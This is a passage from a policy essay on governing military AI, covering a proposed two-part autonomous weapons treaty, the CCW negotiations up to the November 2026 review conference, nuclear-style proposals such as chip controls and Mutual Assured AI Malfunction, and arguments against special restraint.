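Most supporters want a treaty in two parts. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons to keep them under human control. Human Rights Watch (2022) set out this design. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* describes nearly the same position at the ICRC, except that the ICRC defines the first prohibited group as unpredictable weapons. These include weapons that keep learning after launch and weapons whose software is too opaque for the user to foresee what they will attack.

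The regulations would mainly limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. Before any attack, a commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, but that judgement goes out of date. A road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees at six. If the weapon searches a small area for a short time, what the commander knew at launch is still roughly true when it strikes.

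A loitering munition shows how this would work. It is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area and dives onto a target. The same drone could fall under different rules depending on how its operator configures it.

| How the operator uses the munition | Probable treatment under a two-part treaty |
|---|---|
| Watches its camera and picks each target | Outside the treaty, because a human selects the target |
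| Sends it to find air-defence radars over open sea for 30 minutes | Allowed, because the target, area and time are all narrow |
| Sends it to find military vehicles over a town for six hours | Not allowed until the operator cuts the area and the time |
| Sends it to find people carrying rifles | Prohibited, because it targets people |
| Lets it revise its own target profile in flight | Prohibited, because the operator cannot predict what it will strike |

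The second row describes roughly what Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals, has done since the 1990s. A treaty like this would therefore leave some existing weapons in service. The fourth row is now plausible. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a 2021 report by UN investigators that forces in Libya had used loitering munitions that could attack without a data link to an operator. The investigators called this a "fire, forget and find" capability, but they did not establish that the munitions had killed anyone in that mode.

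Some cases do not fit the table. A munition that targets tanks will also kill their crews, so "targets people" has to mean that the software looks for people. Jamming causes another problem. Suppose an operator picks a truck, the enemy cuts the radio link, the truck passes behind a building and the drone locks on to a similar one. A human selected a target, but the drone hit a different one. Drafters would have to settle such cases in detail. They would also have to account for the operator's ability to move a munition from one row to another by changing a setting, which an outsider would struggle to see.

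### The objection to the word "responsible"

Supporters of a treaty also object that the word "responsible", as used in the Political Declaration and at the REAIM summits, can make a weapon respectable. In their view, once governments are discussing whether a weapon's owner is careful, they have stopped asking whether anyone should own it.

Critics of nuclear deterrence have long objected to the idea of a "responsible" nuclear state. They argue that the weapons are dangerous whoever holds them, and that a government that calls itself a responsible owner is giving itself permission to keep them. India's experience supports the critics. Being seen as responsible helped it gain access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up any warheads, and its arsenal has grown since. In military AI, the states that define responsible use are often the ones with the most advanced programmes, and their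 definitions tend to allow what they already plan to buy.

The reply is that no treaty on offer would abolish military AI. Armed forces will keep using software for logistics, intelligence and air defence, so somebody has to say how they should use it. Critics can also hold a government to the label "responsible". The two-part treaty would approve some weapons too. A state whose radar-hunting drones met the limits on area and duration could call them lawful, which is a stronger endorsement than "responsible". I therefore think the complaint is more about who gives approval than about approval itself.

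A treaty sets the standard in a negotiated text that all members can read. Without one, a weapon's owner usually decides whether it counts as "responsible".

### The talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2025

The talks have taken place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members and five protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Supporters of a binding treaty often cite one of the CCW's successes, a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies had adopted them.

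In 2013, CCW members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three such meetings they set up a formal expert group in 2016, and later endorsed 11 guiding principles. The review conference of December 2021 told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations, although the conference was supposed to go further. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said the expert group's meagre conclusions had "disappointed us deeply", in a statement from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority of states that included the United States and Russia.

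In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, then took up autonomous weapons for the first time. Its resolution stressed the urgent need to address them. The ICRC cites 164 votes in favour in committee, and *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* reports 152 in the full Assembly. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.

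The CCW moved more cautiously. In November 2023 its members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations. The group's Dutch chair called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty take part in the same talks. Stop Killer Robots objected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the group would meet for only ten days a year until 2026, the target year for the treaty.

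A second Assembly resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots. The third, in November 2025, won 156 votes in committee but only encouraged "further exchanges", which Stop Killer Robots found extremely disappointing. The United States voted against it this time. We can infer from the votes that most governments want the subject dealt with, but not that 156 of them want a treaty, since none of the resolutions launched negotiations on one.

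Support for negotiations grew anyway. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026, before the main conference began, the expert group adopted its report by consensus. The report defined lethal autonomous weapons and affirmed the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, but it left out a prohibition on weapons designed to strike people, one of the two prohibitions that campaigners wanted.

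### The Seventh Review Conference

CCW members had two proposed timetables to consider when they met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had asked for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led plan called for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Another proposal gave negotiators until 2028 and attracted wider support.

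Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the count at 98 by the middle of the week. JURIST describes these states more precisely as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. That is a looser criterion than signing a joint statement, and a campaign group did the counting, but even if the true number were well below 98, a large bloc would still be in favour.

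*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. On Friday, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight, this was changed to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then to the same instrument without that presumption.

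At about 2 a.m., the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed from the text.

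JURIST reports that the draft final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. States will decide only when the drafting ends whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, said the same about the legal form. It acknowledged that most states had wanted a binding mandate and that the consensus rule had prevented one, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). The ministry still called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called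 the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Both sides are partly right. The group's task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument, which is some progress. The word "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted a binding one five years later. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, and the committee could vote if consensus failed. The CCW mandate doesn't name a treaty as the goal or allow a vote, so Russia or the United States can still stop the text from becoming law in 2028, and each can weaken it in the meantime.

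The United States objected because it preferred voluntary norms and would largely leave controls to each state, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the arms producers whose opposition diluted the agreement.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it told the CCW that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it described the weapons it considered unacceptable as those that act without any human control, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves new behaviour. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban in those terms would barely constrain China. None of the accounts of the final night blames China for the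 outcome, but a majority that wants tighter rules cannot count on China's support either.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that serious states will now have to go elsewhere. One option that stays close to the CCW is to use Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members, 65 of the 128, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 70 CCW members in favour of negotiations, which is enough on paper. But states must adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus, so a single state could still block it at the end.

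The alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, and supporters have good precedents for this. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines without banning them, so Canada invited willing states to write a ban, which they signed in Ottawa the next year. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states signed that ban in 2008. In 2017, 122 states voted for a ban on nuclear weapons at a conference that the UN General Assembly had set up. The United States, Russia and China have not joined any of these three treaties.

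The landmine treaty nevertheless had some effect on the United States. For three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used almost no anti-personnel mines, and Presidents Barack Obama and Joe Biden both restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. Italy, Norway and Spain, which had joined the treaty, got the United States to remove the mines it stored on their territory. The cluster munition treaty had a commercial effect. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, ended production and said the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales.

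The war in Ukraine has since strained both treaties. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions there on a large scale, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Even some members have left. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and by February 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Ukraine, which could not withdraw from the landmine treaty while at war, announced that it was suspending it instead.

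The nuclear ban has done even less to restrain outsiders. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. China, France and India have expanded their arsenals or announced plans to do so since the ban came into force in 2021.

Outside pressure seems to work best on weapons that armed forces can do without. American generals could accept replacing mines with other weapons, but they would not accept replacing nuclear warheads. Autonomous drones look closer to warheads, because one operator can launch many of them and they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. A treaty written without the United States, Russia and China would therefore probably not stop any of the three from building such drones.

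A treaty could still restrain other states that matter. France, Germany and Italy all make advanced weapons and backed a negotiating mandate. If they joined, their companies would have to design weapons within the treaty's limits, and American forces operating from bases in those countries might face awkward requests like those that followed the landmine ban. All three joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties, but they stayed out of the nuclear ban, which conflicts with NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons. The November mandate also gives them a respectable reason to wait until 2028 before choosing between the CCW and a treaty of their own.

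## The case for controlling advanced AI like nuclear material

A pledge on nuclear launch or a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave states free to build any AI model they like. Some researchers would instead limit who can build AI that can defeat rivals' defences, as governments limit who can make highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials at the core of nuclear weapons. They argue that rules on conduct depend on the good faith of the states that have the AI, and that once a state has such a system, its rivals have little means of holding it to a promise.

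Supporters of such controls mainly fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and stay ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI might produce one by locating a country's nuclear-armed submarines and mobile land-based launchers, or by making missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. A pledge of human control would not prevent this, because people could be in full command of the whole operation.

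Nuclear controls focus on material because knowledge is hard to contain. A competent team can learn roughly how a bomb works, but it still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large plants that other governments can usually detect. For AI, the nearest equivalent is compute, the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models.

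### From an AI agency to "Chips for Peace"

The best-known proposal is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023. The AI agency would write safety standards, do technical research, help members use AI and inspect their facilities. If it followed the IAEA closely, it would report violations but leave punishment to governments. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that researchers often discuss this model but mostly stress its limits, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement.

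A few governments can restrict the supply of the most advanced chips without creating a new agency, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track chip shipments, keep inventories, build location features into chips and tighten security around model weights.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a broad set of chip controls called the "AI diffusion rule." It covered chip exports and the storage of advanced model weights, and it sorted countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on close allies. By May the Trump administration was planning to repeal the rule before it took effect, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Controls that a new president can drop are a weak foundation for a lasting international bargain.

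O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a more durable arrangement, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI for catastrophic risks, sharing AI's benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping chips and dangerous models away from states that refuse to join. The commitments support one another, because sharing compensates members for accepting regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting that regulation.

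O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, and proposes instead that a central organisation write standards and each member put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would use their intelligence services to look for cheating. A state that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and software. The benefits of membership need careful design, since a state could otherwise collect chips and model weights and then leave. Subsidised access to a model on someone else's servers avoids much of that problem.

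A related proposal, which Hatz attributes to Emery-Xu and colleagues, adapts the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Their "NPT+" would allow only a limited spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. It might need less intrusive inspections than an AI agency would. But it would divide the world into states that have the technology and states that depend on them, an old complaint against the NPT.

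China is the hardest case for all these plans. O'Keefe would build the system around the United States and its democratic allies, and leaves open whether only democracies could join. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it suspected the United States of trying to preserve its lead. China could reasonably suspect the same of a US-led chip club.

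### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues combine their chip controls with a threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. A state that rushed to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lose control of it and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. They could begin with cyberattacks that quietly degrade the training and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence.

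*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes the strategic picture" among AI superpowers. To keep it stable, states would need to communicate which acts would bring which response, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid mistaken attacks. Openness about data centres and their location could be useful even to governments that reject the threat of sabotage.

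MAIM resembles Cold War deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters a state from using weapons it already has, while MAIM is supposed to deter a state from acquiring a capability, and the sabotage has to come before the capability exists. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, are closer precedents, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. There is therefore little historical evidence that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres, and a leader tempted to race for dominance would know that.

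Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, though it may only cause delay. Timing is also difficult because a bid for dominance may look like any other large commercial project until training ends. After that, the state can copy the weights to another site, so destroying the data centre achieves much less.

### Where AI and nuclear weapons differ

Civilian and military uses are easier to tell apart for nuclear material than for AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, while a weapon normally needs around 90 percent, so an inspector can distinguish them by measuring a sample. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They make the nuclear line sound clearer than it is, since the same centrifuges can produce both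 grades of uranium, and American and British submarines run on weapons-grade fuel. Still, AI models have no equivalent of enrichment level for an inspector to measure.

The difficulty of separating civilian from military models makes a ban on "military models" unworkable and undermines any copy of the NPT's bargain over civilian technology. A limit on capability could still work if it applied to both kinds of model. Rules on use, such as a ban on weapons that target people, do not need the distinction.

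A different problem is that anyone can download and copy a published model, whereas moving reactors and centrifuges across a border is slow and fairly conspicuous. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply strip out a published model's safeguards by training it further. Nobody can recall such a model or count its copies, so numerical limits and non-proliferation rules cannot work for models that are already public. Securing unpublished weights still makes sense, but it may not keep the underlying ideas secret for long. Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, expects ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate.

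States ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A treaty that covered only what armed forces own would miss a model that an army rents from a company. But governments can still license companies, and Klyman and Piliero suggest copying the Outer Space Treaty's rule that states are responsible for what their companies do in space.

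Private ownership of AI helps Chips for Peace, which O'Keefe thinks works best when companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. The plan is weaker when a defence ministry trains or modifies its own models, because the government is then regulating itself. It is therefore least reliable for the most sensitive military systems.

Nuclear weapons also have a visible threshold. The NPT could define its five nuclear-weapon states by when they had tested a weapon, because a test explosion is hard to hide and changes a country's position at once. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) call the value of nuclear weapons binary, since even an old and crude bomb has enormous implications. The value of AI, by contrast, rises by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could be an exception,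 but consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

Recent attempts show how difficult it is to define a threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In his example, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a broad index of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable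 o3.

Outsiders may not even know that the strongest model exists. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the same index, against 179.4 for its best public model, and outsiders learned this because the company chose to publish it. Without a visible threshold, states can't be divided into two classes as they are under the NPT, and MAIM has no clear trigger. Governments could still ban particular uses. They could also tell one another about large training runs, as Klyman and Piliero suggest, without first agreeing on what level of capability is dangerous.

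AI also changes faster than nuclear institutions did. The NPT entered into force 25 years after Hiroshima, and nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. AP (2026), citing an independent assessment, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. The assessors had broad access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Change this fast makes a technical limit outdated if nobody can revise it quickly, but it leaves rules on conduct largely intact.

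The last difference is that AI has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Without that shared experience, governments will struggle to agree on anything that requires a large sacrifice, such as an agency with authority over national data centres. They can still agree on less demanding measures. In October 2026, for example, the United States and China were making progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

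Hiroshima did not persuade the superpowers to accept international control of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. If they are right, an AI disaster would do less to bring about a treaty than a shared belief among American and Chinese leaders that neither country could win the race safely.

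### Learning from nuclear history without copying it

Hatz's review is the most systematic attempt to determine whether the nuclear comparison is worth keeping despite these differences. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up references. The review included the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations.

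Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments were working out how to control it. The second is international security and strategy, which includes MAIM and Chips for Peace. The third is international institutions and agreements. The fourth and newest is domestic safety regulation, including who should pay when an AI system causes a disaster.

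The review's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely similar. Researchers can borrow a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, learn which approaches failed, and discuss radical proposals more easily because governments once took similar ones seriously. Differences can also be informative. For instance, if inspectors cannot monitor software as they monitor nuclear material, that is a reason to look for something physical that they can monitor.

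This is a sensible defence, but Hatz's selection method biases the sample towards it. Researchers who had dismissed the analogy without studying a nuclear case did not qualify, so most of those included had already decided that nuclear history was worth the effort. Hatz also excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements to AI weapons or military decision support, which leaves out much of the debate about armed forces. Very few analogies could fail if discovering that a policy will not transfer counts as a success.

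Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, and conclude that the differences matter more. They would mostly restrict conduct. One of their models is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to stop dangerous manoeuvres between their ships, without limiting the ships themselves. Horowitz and Kahn would rely on existing institutions and technical standards, following the model of the international bodies for civil aviation and telecommunications.

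These critics disagree with Hatz less than they seem to, because they use nuclear history to work out what will fail, which is one of the uses Hatz describes. The real dispute is over whether pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy away from more practical work, as Horowitz and Kahn argue. A review of how researchers use the analogy cannot show whether they are right.

### Chips compared with uranium

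The nuclear model depends heavily on a scarce physical input, and even Klyman and Piliero think governments can control compute to some extent. Horowitz and Kahn are more doubtful. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up in time. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

A more basic difficulty is that the compute a developer needs keeps falling. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, and no new technique will reduce that to 25 grams. For AI, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If that continued for three years, developers could stay within a fixed limit on training compute and still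 build models that would have needed about 23 to 64 times that limit when governments set it.

Kaplan's December 2026 article strengthens this objection. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Laws in California and New York use that figure to decide which models count as frontier models. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate it, but the disclosure does not look like an attempt to escape the rules, because since June the company has been asking governments to lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, which would tend to cover more models.

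This weakens any agreement that limits the size of a single training run, but does less damage to a limit on how many chips a state or company has. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's chips might have enough compute for one run the size of Claude's, but not for the experiments that showed Anthropic how to do it.

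Some of the gains may also be unavailable to states with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a new model design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes the vast majority of apparent progress in pretraining to a handful of methods whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, a state with few chips could read about every new method and still benefit little from most of them.

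Small developers do benefit from public methods and data, however. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 13 months, more slowly than in the estimates of six to eight months. The slower rate is consistent with some methods working only at large scale, but the secret methods of leading companies could also explain it.

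### How quickly others catch up

The gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones roughly indicates how much time control can gain. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a public closed model had first reached each leading downloadable model's score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

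Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4. The earlier analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private data. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Anthropic's internal results suggest. The real lead is therefore probably longer than 93 days, but still short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty.

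China's position complicates the case for chip controls. The United States has restricted China's access to the best AI chips since 2022, yet a Chinese company produced the leading downloadable model. Smuggled chips, computing rented abroad and lessons from American models may all have helped, so this does not prove that chips are unimportant. But it suggests that leaky controls delay a country's progress by months rather than decades.

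To close the gap, both Washington and Beijing would have to restrict the publication of model weights. Washington debated a ban in 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. In October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive state data and behind AI agents that serve national defence, according to the state-owned Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

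According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. So China now accepts that a state may control AI much as it controls other sensitive technology. But China is protecting its own secrets, and the draft would do little about downloadable models, which matter most for proliferation. The draft also falls far short of an agreement with the United States about who else may have advanced AI.

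### What would settle the question about chips

AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Davidson asks them to publish data on how they measure algorithmic progress, which would help show how much the gains depend on scale. If new methods work nearly as well on small clusters, chip controls can only delay other states, but if the methods need huge clusters, the controls also limit what a state can do with published research.

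Companies could also disclose how they divide their compute between research, training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making this split public, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. If experiments use most of the compute, an agreement should count a developer's total chips and rely less on the size of its largest training run.

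A count of AI chips would have to include many owners besides the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A secret military project could be using some of the rest, and chip control will not work unless governments can account for most of that remaining compute.

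How good a model has to be for military use also matters. Horowitz and Kahn suspect that models slightly behind the frontier will be enough for most core military work, including intelligence, logistics and autonomous systems. If so, chip controls could limit how many copies of a model an army runs at once, but not whether it has the capability. Defence ministries could test whether such models are enough by giving the same classified tasks, such as finding a submarine in sonar data, to the best closed model and to one that anyone can download.

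## The case against special restraint

Supporters of voluntary pledges, a treaty or chip controls all assume that military AI needs its own rules. Opponents deny this for five different reasons, and some also draw on an older case against arms control in general. Few reject every kind of commitment. Most object to treaties, or to international bodies with authority over AI, and some support narrower promises.

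### A general technology, like electricity

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who also rejects nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI, argued in 2018 that AI is not a weapon but an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine. No government has proposed arms control for electricity, although every warship and radar needs it. A treaty on "military AI" would have to cover both software that orders spare parts and software that picks targets, and no sensible rule fits both. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, takes a similar view of civilian rules. He told a G20 meeting that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to Outlook Business' *The US has urged G20 nations to avoid introducing new AI regulations*.

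*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) compares AI with weapons that states have managed to restrain. The entries below are Dasdan's qualitative judgements and do not follow from the paper's computer-checked proofs about why groups fail to cooperate.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Reasons to develop it | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
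| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Inspectors can observe materials | Software is hard to observe, large-scale compute less so |
| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
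| Time to agree on rules | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

Dasdan considers the overlap between civilian and military AI the most important barrier, because a country that restricted its military AI would also have to restrict its economy.

This comparison is flawed because it sets a whole technology against particular weapons. Several entries change if we compare one use of AI with one weapon. A human-operated drone is an obvious substitute for one that hunts people on its own, and a government would gain little prestige by letting software launch its missiles. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, though they have never restricted the electricity that powers them. Horowitz's own work also supports this objection, since *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2020 paper he co-wrote in favour of confidence-building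 measures for military AI.

Opponents can still say that nobody agrees on how to define the narrower categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained in July that "autonomous weapons" had no agreed meaning. Six weeks later the CCW's expert group adopted a definition by consensus, so this problem now looks smaller. The electricity argument is stronger against chip controls, because the same chips run software for hospitals and armies.

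### The law that already applies

Russia and the United States have both argued in Geneva that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Members of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Russia, must also check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The United States is not a member, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons anyway. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat existing law or forbid weapons that an army could use lawfully, and a government willing to bomb civilians would be unlikely to obey a special rule about drones.

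Weapons reviews are a weak safeguard, however. The state that wants the weapon conducts the review, usually in secret, and only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a formal procedure. A software update can change how a weapon behaves after the review, and a program that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon. Humanitarian law also barely covers false missile warnings or drones that stray across a border in peacetime, the dangers most of the nuclear-style pledges address.

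American practice supports this reply. A 2012 Pentagon directive required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. No treaty required this, so the Pentagon evidently thought the general law left something out. Opponents could say that national policy filled the gap without an international agreement, but a rival cannot rely on a policy that the next defence secretary can rewrite.

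### Restraint and the state that cheats

In November 2026, *60 Minutes* asked President Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that he did not want regulations to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

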